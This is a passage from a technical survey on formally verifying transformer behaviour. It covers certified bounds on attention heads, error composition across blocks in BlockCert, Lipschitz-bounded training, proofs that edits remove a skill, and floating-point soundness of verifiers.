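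None of the results in this table is a proof, because the bounds rely on an estimate of the remainder that could be too small. Zhang and colleagues argue that the bounds are still sound because a proven upper limit on the remainder is always larger than their estimate, but the true remainder could lie between the two. In a four-layer test model at ε = 0.005, the proven limit after three layers was 125, about 2,000 times the estimate of 0.061. Using the proven limit would have made the bounds vacuous, because the normalised vectors in that model have only eight entries, each no larger than about 2.6 before the learned scale and shift.

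In a test of GPT-2's next-token predictions, Zhang and colleagues first multiplied a similar sampled estimate by a safety factor of 1.5, but attacks changed two of the predictions they had certified. They raised the factor to 2, which reduced the share of predictions certified at ε = 0.002 from 54% to 40%, and the attacks found no more failures. Because they chose the new factor to withstand these attacks, it offers no guarantee against stronger ones.

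Some of the published figures also look inconsistent with soundness. A sound method cannot certify a larger share of cases than survive an attack. For attention mass in GPT-2's first layer at ε = 0.005, Zhang and colleagues certified 85.4% of cases, but only 44.8% survived the attacks. If the two figures are for the same property, the attacks succeeded in at least 40% of cases despite certification. The average certified range of entropy was 0.229, narrower than the 0.269 that the attacks reached. In the last layer of the four-layer model, Zhang and colleagues certified the top token in 85% of cases at ε = 0.005, but only 80% survived.

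Either these columns measure different things or some certificates are false. The 450 trials without a counterexample can't show which, because they tested the models' final predictions, not their attention. The top-token figures for GPT-2's first layer have no such conflict, so they give no similar reason to doubt the result for heads 0.1 and 0.10.

### Bounding what a head writes

A stable top token does not guarantee a stable output, so Ataei bounds the output itself along a chosen direction. This is closer to bounding a residual, because if the surrogate always outputs what the head outputs on the original text, a bound on how far the head's output moves is also a bound on the residual in that direction.

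Vertex-Softmax is too loose here because it bounds scores and values separately. If a change to a token raises its score but lowers its value, the bound still combines the highest score with the highest value, although no input produces both.

To keep them together, Ataei introduces a new variable for every product of two uncertain quantities and requires the table of these variables to be *positive semidefinite*. Every table of actual products meets this condition. For two quantities u and v, it implies that (uv)² ≤ u²·v², so the variable for uv can't be large while those for u² and v² are small. The error of the resulting bound shrinks with the square of the radius, so halving the radius divides the error by about four, while the distance the output can move only halves.

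Ataei tested this on all 144 heads of GPT-2 with five texts, measuring the output at the fifth token. The region was a ball around each of the head's normalised input vectors, with a radius given as a percentage of the vector's length. The table shows the median error of each bound, divided by the range over which the output could actually move.

| Radius | IBP | CROWN | CROWN, optimised slopes | Ataei's bound |
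|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 7.2 | 0.083 | 0.072 | 0.009 |
| 0.5% | 15.3 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.048 |
| 1% | 19.2 | 2.17 | 1.72 | 0.098 |

Ataei's bound was tighter than CROWN's for every head, text and radius in the comparison. It took a median of 22 seconds to compute for five tokens, 115 seconds for nine and 382 seconds for thirteen. CROWN took about 0.02 seconds or less for five tokens.

CROWN also did far better than IBP here, whereas Zhang and colleagues found that it did worse on GPT-2. Their IBP multiplies the query and key matrices together before bounding the score, which keeps cancellations that their version of CROWN loses, so their comparison is a poor guide to how the standard tools perform.

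Ataei calculates upper bounds with a numerical solver, whose answers can be slightly too low. In a preliminary run, 230 of 60,154 supposed upper bounds were lower than a value that some input reached. Ataei therefore uses the solver's answer only as a starting point for a separate bound that is valid however inaccurate the answer is, much as in a posteriori verification. Ataei includes an allowance for rounding errors in this last step but acknowledges that it does not amount to a proof by interval arithmetic.

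These bounds cover one head and leave out the layers before it. Ataei also measured how well CROWN bounds the error of replacing one GPT-2 layer with a linear approximation, the kind of remainder that Zhang and colleagues estimate by sampling. The theory predicted that CROWN would overestimate the error by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii, CROWN's actual overestimates were 1.3 to 2.3 times the predicted ones.

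### What a radius means for text

Text changes only by whole tokens, and balls with radii of 0.001 to 0.002 are too small to contain even one changed word. The closest two of BERT-tiny's 30,522 token vectors differ by at most 0.030 in any entry, and the 3 to 7% in the calibration by Zhang and colleagues is the radius as a share of that distance. Measured the same way, the median distance from a token to its nearest neighbour is 0.106, so for a typical token the radii are only 1 to 2% of the distance to its nearest neighbour.

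The certificates apply to someone who can alter the vectors directly, which a person typing text cannot do. Zhang and colleagues made this comparison only for BERT-tiny, so it doesn't show how large the radii are in GPT-2.

They also tried regions that do contain other sentences. For each of three sets of five paraphrases, all with the same number of tokens, they built a polynomial zonotope containing all five. These regions were up to 3,500 times as wide as the small balls. In BERT-tiny's first layer, one head kept its top token in 43 to 57% of cases, depending on the set, and the other in 0 to 57%. The small balls had shown no difference between the two heads. However, each region consists of blends of whole sentences, so it may not contain a sentence that mixes words from different paraphrases.

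Individual word changes can be easier to handle exactly than a continuous region. Ataei proves that if each token comes from an explicit list, the exact worst case for one head is fast to compute. The method tries each candidate for the query in turn and then treats the other tokens separately. With 13 tokens and ten candidates for each, it computes only about 1,200 scores to cover 10¹³ possible texts.

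The exact method works directly for heads in the first layer, where each vector depends only on one token and its position. In later layers, each vector mixes information from several tokens, so the lists are no longer independent. Ataei's experiments on GPT-2 use balls instead of lists, but the duplicate-token explanation of head 0.10 would suit the exact method well. GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens, so comparing every possible query with every possible key takes about 2.5 billion scores for each pair of positions. This calculation is manageable, and it would show for which tokens the head scores an earlier copy higher than any other token that could appear in the text.

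## Replacing and editing parts of a transformer

Ataei's bounds cover only a single attention head. A claim about a whole language model also needs a limit on how much an error in one part can grow by the time it reaches the output. Transformers consist of *blocks*, each containing an attention layer and an MLP. A standard theorem combines the errors of separate blocks into one bound.

### How errors pass from block to block

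Let B₁, …, Bₙ be a model's blocks and B̂₁, …, B̂ₙ their surrogates. Suppose that, for every input x in the region under study,

‖B̂ᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)‖ ≤ εᵢ,

and that B̂ᵢ has a Lipschitz constant Lᵢ, so moving its input by a distance d moves its output by at most Lᵢd. The theorem states that the complete surrogate and the complete model then differ by at most

Σᵢ εᵢ · Lᵢ₊₁ · Lᵢ₊₂ · … · Lₙ.

To prove it, run both versions on the same input and let eᵢ be the distance between them after i blocks. If x enters block i of the model and x̂ enters block i of the surrogate, then

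B̂ᵢ(x̂) − Bᵢ(x) = [B̂ᵢ(x̂) − B̂ᵢ(x)] + [B̂ᵢ(x) − Bᵢ(x)].

The first bracket compares the same block on two inputs that are eᵢ₋₁ apart, so its size is at most Lᵢeᵢ₋₁. The size of the second is at most εᵢ. Therefore eᵢ ≤ Lᵢeᵢ₋₁ + εᵢ, which is the same recurrence as in the crosscoder proofs. Since e₀ = 0,

e₁ ≤ ε₁, e₂ ≤ L₂ε₁ + ε₂, e₃ ≤ L₃L₂ε₁ + L₃ε₂ + ε₃,

and so on up to n.

If every constant is 1, the errors add up, so ten blocks with errors of 0.001 each give a total error of at most 0.01. If every constant is 2, the total can reach 1.023.

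The proof uses only the surrogate's Lipschitz constants, so a surrogate smoother than the original would give a better bound. If the constants hold only in a limited region, the proof must also show that both versions stay inside it.

### BlockCert

*BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) applied this theorem to TinyLlama, a language model with 1.1 billion parameters and 22 blocks, numbered 0 to 21. Andric wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so the theorem itself is not in doubt. However, its conclusion is only as reliable as the errors and constants used in it.

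BlockCert makes a surrogate by copying a block's weights into a separate program that performs the same operations. In exact arithmetic the residual would be zero, so the measured errors come only from numerical differences between the two programs. A small error therefore confirms that the second program reproduces the first, but doesn't explain what the block computes. Andric acknowledges that understanding the copied weights still takes interpretive work.

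For each block, BlockCert produces a file of measurements together with cryptographic hashes of the weights, so anyone can rerun the comparison and check the figures. Andric calls these files certificates but distinguishes them from formal proofs. The measurements cover only sampled inputs (ten prompts with 251 tokens in total in the main TinyLlama tests), whereas the theorem needs an error limit that holds for every input in the region.

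Some of the listed errors may not be the largest in the sample. The "worst-case" errors for blocks 5 and 15 match the mean errors Andric gives elsewhere. At block 15, about 95% of tokens had errors below a threshold, and Andric gives 0.01 as an example of one. If that was the threshold used, the other 5% must have averaged nearly 0.3 to bring the mean up to 0.024. The largest error would then be more than ten times the listed one.

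| Block | Listed error | Attention constant | MLP constant | Block constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.002 | 570 | 1,100 | 600,000 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 150 | 1,300 | 210,000 |
| 10 | 0.011 | 120 | 1,500 | 180,000 |
| 15 | 0.024 | 100 | 1,600 | 160,000 |
| 20 | 0.041 | 260 | 1,900 | 490,000 |

The block constant is (1 + attention constant) × MLP constant, where the 1 accounts for the input that the attention layer adds its output to. (The MLP also adds its output to its input, so its factor should have a 1 too unless Andric's MLP constant already includes it. The difference is less than 0.1%.)

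Now apply the theorem as if the model had only these five blocks. The four later constants multiply the error of block 0, which contributes

0.002 × 210,000 × 180,000 × 160,000 × 490,000 ≈ 6 × 10¹⁸.

With all 22 blocks, and constants no smaller than 160,000, that contribution would exceed 10¹⁰⁶. The largest residual Andric observed anywhere in the model was about 2.13, and the replayed model's perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) matched the original's to within 0.00006. The bound is vacuous, and Andric describes it as many orders of magnitude too large.

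Even this huge number is not a proven bound, because the MLP constants, which Andric obtained by bound propagation, cover only a ball of radius 1. The theorem's error estimate exceeds that radius almost immediately, since block 5 alone could turn an error of 0.002 into one of 420.

The attention constants come from the weight matrices' spectral norms, the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector. *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2020) proves that ordinary attention has no Lipschitz constant when its inputs can be arbitrarily large. A valid constant therefore also needs a limit on the inputs, and Andric does not state one.

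Andric also edited the model by scaling the output of block 15's MLP to 33%. This changed the block's output by 4.26 and the model's final activations by up to 42.23. The change grew about tenfold over the six remaining blocks, or by a factor of 1.5 per block. If each of those blocks had the smallest constant in the table, the theorem's bound on the final change would be 7 × 10³¹.

### Making the product smaller

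Errors also grow slowly in other language models. In *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers*, Basu, Basu and Deb (2026) disturbed the input vectors of six models with 117 million to 8 billion parameters and tracked the squared relative error from layer to layer. The relative error is the length of the error divided by the length of the activation vector. Its square fell at every step in GPT-2 Small. In the other five models, the largest increase in a single step was a factor of 1.11 to 2.05, depending on the model.

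The worst-case stretch factors of the individual sublayers were far larger, roughly 300 to 13,000. The residual stream also grows, which partly explains the difference. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, the error became about 5.5 times as long, but the activation vector became 11 times as long, so the relative error halved. In a seventh model, LLaMA-2-7B, the first layer instead multiplied the squared relative error by 9.4.

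Basu and colleagues also use the composition formula, and they checked its two-layer case in Lean. They replace each layer's Lipschitz constant with the factor by which the layer increases the norm of the activations. The product of these factors stayed below 530 for models of up to 7 billion parameters. But a layer can magnify errors without increasing the norm of its input. For example, the function 100x − 99 maps 1 to 1 but multiplies any error in x by 100. Basu and colleagues therefore call their result an empirical diagnostic, not a worst-case guarantee.

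A proof could get closer to the measured growth by using *local* Lipschitz constants, which need to hold only in a small region. These can be much smaller than global ones. For example, ReLU(100(x − 5)) has a constant of 100 overall but 0 for inputs below 5. *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation* (2022) computes local constants with the same kind of method that bounds a network's outputs.

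Limiting the size of attention's inputs makes its local constant finite. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) proves that the constant then grows no faster than the square root of the text's length. On real text in BERT and GPT-2, it grew roughly as the fourth root. Going from 16 to 256 tokens would therefore about double the constant in practice and at most quadruple the proven limit. However, a finite constant above 1 still compounds over 22 blocks.

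Another option is to train the model so that its constants stay small. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, did this with transformers of 145 million parameters. They limited the weight matrices throughout training, removed layer normalisation and rescaled the attention scores. They also changed how blocks add to the residual stream, because x + block(x) can double an error even if the block itself never magnifies one. With N layers, they used

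((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x),

which has a constant of at most 1 if the block does.

A model with a proven Lipschitz constant below 10 predicted 21.2% of tokens correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model. To match the ordinary model, Newhouse and colleagues had to relax the limits until the proven constant reached 10²⁶⁴. Even so, that model's largest activation on a batch of 393,000 tokens was 160, compared with 148,480 for the ordinary model. A much smaller model trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a constant below 2. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of ten years of such training, reports no known case of a transformer certified at radii comparable to those for convolutional image networks.

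The third remedy is to track the error's direction and its relation to the input, as well as its length. Suppose that each block computes x − x/2, so the error halves at every block. A proof that bounds the two terms separately would allow the error to grow by a factor of 1 + ½ = 1.5 per block, or about 7,500 over 22 blocks. Differential verification keeps the information about direction and input that lets the terms cancel.

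Copied weights are the easiest case for this method, because every difference between paired neurons is exactly 0. In exact arithmetic, the method would prove every BlockCert surrogate equal to its original block without Lipschitz constants, leaving only rounding errors to bound. If a surrogate actually simplified a block, some differences would be nonzero, and a tool would have to bound them through attention and normalisation. VeryDiff, the tool of Teuber and colleagues, handles only feed-forward networks.

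### Proving that an edit removed a skill

A bound on how far an edit moves a model's outputs does not determine how the model's behaviour changes. Andric's edit to block 15 was meant to make TinyLlama refuse harmful requests. Counted by key phrases, refusals rose from 0 to 3 out of 12, and the model still answered all 12 harmless requests. The same distance of 42.23 could have come with a much better or much worse result. *Certified Mechanistic Edits* (Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha, 2026) raises this objection to BlockCert and proves statements about the behaviour itself.

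Their smallest model has two inputs between 0 and 1, 16 ReLU neurons, and one output for each of two skills, A and B. Output A should be positive when the first input exceeds 0.5, and output B when the second does. An edit *removes* skill A over a region if output A is at most 0 at every point where it should be positive in that region. It *preserves* skill B if output B stays positive throughout one chosen region and non-positive throughout another. The *certified radius* is how far a region can expand on every side before the proof fails.

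For ReLU networks, Uddin and colleagues use Z3, a program that determines whether a set of logical and linear conditions has a solution. They convert every weight to an exact fraction, split each ReLU into its two cases, and use Z3 to search for an input that violates the claim. If none exists, the claim is proved. Otherwise, Z3 returns a counterexample. Repeating this with different radii narrows down the largest radius for which the claim holds.

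| Model | Size | Perturbed dimensions | Method | Removal radius | Preservation radius (before the edit) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy, separate skills | 2 inputs, 16 neurons | 2 | Exact | ≥ 0.6 | 0.0996 (0.0996) |
| Toy, entangled skills | 2 inputs, 16 neurons | 2 | Exact | ≥ 0.6 | 0.0961 (0.0961) |
| Deeper ReLU network | 3 inputs, layers of 12 and 8 | 3 | Exact | ≥ 0.5 | 0.0742 (0.0938) |
| Threshold-gate transformer | width 8, 2 heads | 48 | Exact | 0.0156 | 0.0125 (0.0344) |
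| Modular-addition transformer | width 8, 2 heads | 40 | Exact | ≥ 0.05 | ≥ 0.002 |
| Softmax transformer | width 64, 4 heads, 2 layers | 448 | CROWN | 0.0091 | 0.0079 and 0.0098 |

The radii depend on where the regions start. In the entangled toy model, the region where B should be positive starts at 0.6, so a correct network can't have a radius much above 0.1. The proved radius of 0.0961 extends the region down to 0.5039, almost exactly where the edited network's boundary lies. The remaining distance to the correct boundary at 0.5 is therefore an error in the network, not looseness in the proof.

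The threshold-gate transformer replaces the softmax with on-off gates, which Z3 can handle. One query covers every possible six-token text and small changes to the token vectors. Checking each choice of tokens separately took too long, so Uddin and colleagues let each position hold any weighted mixture of token vectors. This larger set contains all the real texts, so anything proved for the whole set also holds for them.

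The edit switched off an attention head and three MLP neurons. Switching off only the heads, or only the MLP, left skill A working. The combined edit removed A and left B working, but cut B's radius from 0.0344 to 0.0125. The exact method does not scale much further. A query that allowed changes to the vectors ran out of time on a model of width 12 instead of 8, even with a single head.

### CROWN and attack bracketing

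A standard transformer uses softmax and layer normalisation, which involve exponentials and divisions that Z3's linear arithmetic can't express. Uddin and colleagues therefore switched to CROWN. They first ran it on the toy network, where it gave the same radii as the exact solver (0.5 for removal and 0.0996 for both preservation claims). This agreement is a useful test of the software, but it doesn't show that CROWN's bounds stay tight on a transformer.

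No exact answer is available for the transformer, so Uddin and colleagues use an attack to find an upper bound on each radius. The attack starts inside a ball around the input and repeatedly moves in the direction that most weakens the claim, returning to the ball whenever it steps outside. The true radius lies between the largest radius that CROWN certifies and the smallest at which the attack finds a violation.

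| Claim | Certified by CROWN | Broken by the attack | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| B preserved, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
| B preserved, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

In this *attack bracketing*, no certified radius exceeds the radius found by the attack, so there is no sign of a false certificate. Uddin and colleagues attribute the gaps between the two radii to looseness in CROWN, but a weak attack would also widen them. The true radius for the second preservation claim could be close to 0.01 or close to 0.1.

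The edit to this model is also a weaker test of an explanation. A search found no set of heads and neurons that carried skill A separately from skill B, so Uddin and colleagues blocked attention at particular positions instead. Accuracy on A fell to chance, while accuracy on B stayed at 100%. The proof shows what blocking attention at those positions does, but it does not locate a circuit for A. Uddin and colleagues claim to cover every possible text only for the models they solved exactly.

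As with BERT-tiny, the regions are far too small to contain a changed word. Replacing one token with another moves the input by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius for removal.

### What testing can miss

Uddin and colleagues prove that no fixed, finite set of tests can establish removal. Given any set of test inputs, choose a point c that lies between the tested values of the first input x, and a width w small enough that no tested value falls between c − w and c + w. Three ReLU neurons can then produce

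β·[ReLU(x − (c − w)) − 2·ReLU(x − c) + ReLU(x − (c + w))].

This is a narrow tent of height βw that is zero at every test input. Suppose we add it to output A, subtract βw/2, and let the edit delete everything else that feeds A. Every test then gives −βw/2, so the skill seems to be gone, but the output is positive within w/2 of c. The argument still works if each test depends on the answers to earlier ones, provided that the tester follows a deterministic rule and sees only outputs.

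They built such a network and tested it on a grid of 40,401 points. It passed at every point, but Z3 found the skill still present in a band 0.0006 wide. Because a constructed example could be dismissed as contrived, they also searched ordinary trained models. Three of 160 models with four or five inputs had edits that passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests but that Z3 refuted. None of the 160 models with two or three inputs had such edits.

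None of the two million random inputs fell in the surviving regions of those three models, so with 95% confidence each region covers less than 0.00015% of all inputs. Such a failure would hardly ever occur by chance, but it matters more if someone is looking for it, as people do when they try to get around a model's safety training.

After a skill is removed, the output can still depend on the input that used to trigger it. For example, output A might vary between −11 and −1 with that input, so it is never positive but still carries information about the input. Uddin and colleagues measure this by giving Z3 two copies of the edited network whose inputs differ only in the forbidden part, and bounding the difference between their outputs. In the toy network with separate skills, the edit reduced this difference from 22 to less than 0.001. In the toy network with entangled skills, the difference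 fell only from 63 to 10, although the removal was proved. In the threshold-gate transformer, the difference was exactly 0.

### Deleting neurons and steering

*Steering* adds a fixed vector to a network's activations instead of deleting anything. In a network with one hidden layer, Uddin and colleagues prove exactly how the two kinds of edit are related when steering lowers the inputs of the circuit's neurons by a dose s. The result equals the output after deletion plus

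Σⱼ wⱼ · ReLU(zⱼ − s),

where zⱼ is the original input to neuron j and wⱼ its output weight. Once s exceeds every zⱼ, steering and deletion are identical.

A larger dose is not always safer below that point. In one example, three neurons have constant inputs of 1, 2 and 3 and output weights of 4, −4 and 2, and the output after deletion is −1. A dose of 1 gives −1 − 4 + 4 = −1, so the skill is gone. A dose of 2 also silences the neuron with weight −4 and gives −1 + 2 = 1, so the skill returns.

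Researchers often steer with the difference between average activations with and without the skill, which also affects neurons outside the circuit. In the toy model with separate skills, a dose of 4 reduced skill B's radius from 0.0996 to 0.0908 and a dose of 16 reduced it to 0.0656, while deletion left it unchanged. On the threshold-gate transformer, no dose of this steering both removed skill A and preserved skill B.

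These proofs all depend on an exact rule for when a skill is present, such as whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks. Uddin and colleagues point out that nobody has such a rule for deciding whether a real language model's output shows a harmful skill.

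## The network as it actually runs

The exact proofs that Uddin and colleagues obtained contain no rounding errors, because their solver works with fractions. But the network in those proofs makes no rounding errors either, whereas real hardware rounds at almost every operation. A proof about a running network therefore has to deal with three separate computations:

- the *real network* f, which evaluates the formula in exact real arithmetic;
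- the *executed network* f̂, which evaluates the same formula in floating point on particular hardware and software;
- the verifier's own calculation of the bound.

Outward rounding accounts only for rounding errors in the verifier's calculation. Running the network introduces further errors, which can put f̂(x) outside an interval that contains f(x).

For a residual bound, the missing piece is a number ρ that limits the distance between f and f̂ over the region. If ‖f(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ and ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ρ, then

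‖f̂(x) − g(x)‖ ≤ δ + ρ.

The surrogate's top logit must then lead by more than 2(δ + ρ) to guarantee that the running network gives the same answer. If the surrogate also runs in floating point, its rounding error adds another term. The bounds in the earlier sections generally leave out ρ. The brute-force proof for the maximum-finding transformers is an exception, because Gross and colleagues ran the network itself on every input.

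### When the order of addition changes

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier *theoretically sound* if it correctly bounds the network's output in exact real arithmetic, and *practically sound* if it bounds every output that the deployed network can return. They prove, using only a sum of fixed numbers, that theoretical soundness does not imply practical soundness.

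The earlier example of 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ in single precision shows why. A machine that adds from left to right returns 0, and outward rounding in the same order gives [0, 2]. But a verifier that computes (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 gets [1, 1], which contains the exact sum but not the machine's result.

The interval computed for a sum contains the exact real value whatever the order of addition. It also contains the machine's result if the verifier adds in the machine's order at the same precision, because each rounded result lies between the exact result rounded down and the exact result rounded up. But Szász and colleagues prove that if the hardware may use any order, then for some inputs and some orders the verifier's interval does not contain a result that the hardware can return. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same problem, since they reduce to interval evaluation for a sum of constants. Zonotopes give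 slightly wider intervals, but the same theorem holds for them.

A verifier could try to follow the orders that give the smallest and largest results, but there is no simple rule for finding them. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest, whether by value or by absolute value, does not always work, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the problem is NP-hard. All the verifiers they tested missed some behaviour that depended on how the network was deployed.

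A verifier can avoid this search by using the allowance γₙ · Σ|xᵢyᵢ| for a sum of n products, which holds for every order of summation. In the example, the absolute values of the numbers in the two additions sum to about 2²⁵, so the allowance is about 4 and the enclosure is roughly [−3, 5]. This is much wider than [1, 1], but it contains every result the machine could return.

The order of additions commonly changes when a language model runs on a server. *LLM-42* (2026) explains that servers process requests in batches whose size depends on traffic, and that GPU programs split up their sums differently for different batch sizes. The same prompt can therefore produce slightly different logits at busy and quiet times.

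### Adding rounding to a Lipschitz certificate

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, bounds ρ for ordinary ReLU classifiers and uses the bound in a certificate. The certificate starts from a standard check in real arithmetic. Let m(x) be the margin by which the predicted class leads another class, and L a Lipschitz constant of that margin. If m(x) > Lε for every other class, every input within distance ε of x gets the same prediction as x.

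The executed network has no Lipschitz constant, because rounding can make its output jump by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. But L usually overestimates the network's sensitivity, possibly by enough to cover the rounding error. Murray tested this on a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that is formally verified and computes in exact fractions. For each of the certifier's three float32 (single-precision) image models, a search found inputs whose certified radius contained a differently classified input.

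These false certificates appeared only at radii of about 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶, while the models' standard radii are 0.141 to 0.3. A search starting from real test images found none at the standard radii, so the danger for ordinary float32 models is mostly theoretical. But when Murray altered the weights to magnify rounding errors, 0.25 to 7.9% of the certificates at the standard radii were false, although accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The Lipschitz constants did not change, so a certifier that ignores rounding cannot distinguish the altered models from the originals.

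Murray's correction begins with the standard model of rounding error. If ∘ is one of the four basic operations and fl stands for the computed result, then

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + d) + e, with |d| ≤ u and |e| ≤ a.

In float32, u is 2⁻²⁴ and a is 2⁻¹⁵⁰. The second error term, e, covers results so close to zero that the format can no longer hold all their digits. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) gives an example from attention in which dropping e makes the bound false. One token has a score of 0 and a value of 0, and 1,024 others each have a score of −104.5 and a value of 2⁶⁰. Float32 rounds exp(−104.5) to zero, so the head returns 0 when the exact output is about 2⁻⁸¹. The relative error is 100%, but a model with only relative errors would allow just a few parts in 10 million.

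Next, let D_ℓ be a limit on the distance between the real and the executed activations after layer ℓ, for every input in the ball of radius ε. It follows the same kind of recurrence as the errors of surrogate blocks:

D_ℓ = α_ℓ · D_ℓ₋₁ + β_ℓ.

For a ReLU layer, α_ℓ is slightly larger than the spectral norm of the weight matrix W, and β_ℓ bounds the rounding error the layer adds. Apart from small terms for the bias and results near zero, β_ℓ is about (n + 1)u · ‖|W|‖ · r, where n is the number of inputs to the layer, |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and r bounds the Euclidean norm of the layer's input vector.

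The last layer converts these limits into two errors in the margin, E_ctr at the centre x and E_ball anywhere in the ball. The certificate requires

m̂(x) − E_ctr − Lε − E_ball > 0 for every other class,

where m̂(x) is the margin that the executed network produces. Subtracting E_ctr gives a lower limit on the real margin at x. Subtracting Lε extends that limit to every other input in the ball, and subtracting E_ball converts it back into a limit for the executed network.

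This analysis fails if a number becomes too large for the format. Before bounding a layer's rounding error, the certifier therefore checks that no product in a dot product, and no sum of the products' absolute values, can overflow. The check uses the deviation from the previous layer, so the certifier does both calculations one layer at a time, starting from D₀ = 0 because the input is exact.

### Spectral norms that are never too low

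The certificate is sound only if the values it uses for the spectral norms are upper bounds. Power iteration, the usual way to estimate these norms, approaches the true value from below. The Frobenius norm is always an upper bound, but in Murray's hidden layers it was 4 to 16 times the spectral norm, which would inflate the product over all layers by a factor of 10⁴ to 10¹⁰.

*Gram iteration* starts from the Frobenius norm and tightens it. Set A₀ = M and compute

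Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀ · Aₖ₋₁.

Each step squares the spectral norm, so after n steps

‖M‖ = ‖Aₙ‖^(1/2ⁿ) ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ),

where ‖·‖_F is the Frobenius norm. The repeated roots shrink the overestimate. For example, the 100 × 100 identity matrix has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. After twelve steps the bound is 10^(1/4096), or about 1.0006.

Tobler and colleagues carried out these products in exact fractions, which took tens of hours for the CIFAR-10 model. Murray computes them in double precision and bounds the rounding error of each product with γ, as for any other dot product. The program also rescales each matrix to prevent overflow and measures the error this introduces. At the end, it adds each step's error before taking the corresponding root, so the result cannot fall below the true norm. The CIFAR-10 model now takes 19.5 seconds, and the norms agree with the exact method's to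 within 3.5 parts in 10¹¹.

Murray proved the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant like Lean. The proofs cover the rounding bounds, the overflow conditions, the certificate and the whole Gram procedure. They assume ten standard facts about spectral norms and the usual axioms of Rocq's library.

The proof does not cover the program that issues the certificates, which is about 2,000 lines of Python. Murray checked it by other means, including comparing its outputs with those of the verified certifier. The Rocq proofs also cover only one order of addition, although the error bound proved on paper holds for any order. And they assume that very small results keep as many digits as the format allows. TensorFlow sets such results to zero in float32, and Murray covers that case only on paper.

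### What soundness cost

The table gives the percentage of test images that each method classified correctly and certified. GPUPoly is a GPU version of DeepPoly that can account for floating-point execution.

| Model | Murray, real | Murray, float32 | Murray, float32 with measurements | GPUPoly, real | GPUPoly, float32 (generous) | GPUPoly, float32 (as shipped) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40 | 95.17 | 95.31 | 97.09 | 96.73 | 90.46 |
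| Fashion-MNIST | 79.54 | 78.47 | 79.08 | 49.43 | 17.49 | 0.02 |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95 | 16.96 | 27.52 | 41.26 | 3.00 | 0.02 |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37 | 74.54 | 75.01 | 74.46 | 52.13 | 0.00 |
| EMNIST, 47 classes | 71.25 | 68.33 | 70.06 | 54.54 | 0.69 | 0.00 |

The version with measurements replaces some worst-case bounds with bounds specific to the image. It runs the network once in double precision, measures how far the float32 activations are from that run, and adds a proven bound on the double-precision run's own error. The same run gives tighter bounds on the size of the activations.

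With its default settings, GPUPoly proved almost nothing in float32 on four of the five models. Even the generous setting, which is unsound because it leaves out some rounding errors, lost most of its certificates on three models. GPUPoly adds an allowance for rounding error at every product in its analysis, and these allowances compound through the network. Its input regions were also smaller than Murray's, which should have made its task easier. However, all the networks had been trained to have small Lipschitz constants, which favours Murray's method. Interpretability researchers can't expect this of a given model.

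CIFAR-10 also had the largest loss in Murray's results. The architecture doesn't explain this, because the 62-class EMNIST model has the same hidden layers and lost only about one percentage point. Rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the network, while the allowance Lε grows with the radius of the region. On CIFAR-10, the bound on the input's length was 207 times the radius, compared with 35 times on EMNIST. Shrinking a region makes most bounds tighter but hardly reduces the rounding term, so rounding matters most for the tiny regions in which researchers have certified attention heads.

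On a particle-physics task, widening the hidden layers from 128 to 1,024 neurons increased the loss of certificates from 0.42 to 5.93 percentage points. The measurements recovered about four fifths of that loss. In float16, which has 11 significant binary digits, neither tool certified anything.

### A dot product in a language model

Language models have longer dot products and often use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only 8 significant binary digits. A model with around eight billion parameters typically has vectors of length 4,096. In float32, the allowance for a dot product of that length is about 0.00024 · Σ|xᵢyᵢ|. If each product is about 0.01 in absolute value, the sum is about 41 and the allowance is about 0.01. With mixed signs, the dot product would typically be about 0.6, so the worst-case error is under 2% of it.

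In bfloat16, u is 2⁻⁸ and nu is 16, so the formula nu/(1 − nu), which requires nu < 1, no longer applies. Murray uses the form (1 + u)ⁿ − 1, which is valid for every n, but here it gives a bound of about 8.6 million, too large to be useful. Sums in bfloat16 can in fact have large errors. If a program adds 4,096 ones in bfloat16, one at a time, the total stops at 256 because 257 is not representable and rounds back to 256.

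Hardware avoids this by multiplying 16-bit numbers but adding up the products in a wider format. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, describe such higher-precision sums as established practice. If the sum is in float32 and only the result goes back to bfloat16, the error is at most about

0.00024 · Σ|xᵢyᵢ| + 0.004 · |result|.

This is no longer vacuous, but it limits how small any residual bound can be. Between 8 and 16, neighbouring bfloat16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so storing an activation of that size can change it by up to 0.031. A researcher who proves δ = 0.001 for such an activation in exact arithmetic can claim only about 0.03 for the network that runs, before counting any error from earlier layers.

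Errors from earlier layers are the larger problem. Budzinskiy and colleagues derive a rounding bound for an entire transformer, again by multiplying the error at each sublayer by a factor for every later sublayer. They call the worst-case bound for GPT-2 XL practically vacuous. The bound also omits terms proportional to u², so it would need some work to become a strict proof. They also measured rounding errors on 100 texts against a double-precision run, and these grew only slowly with depth.

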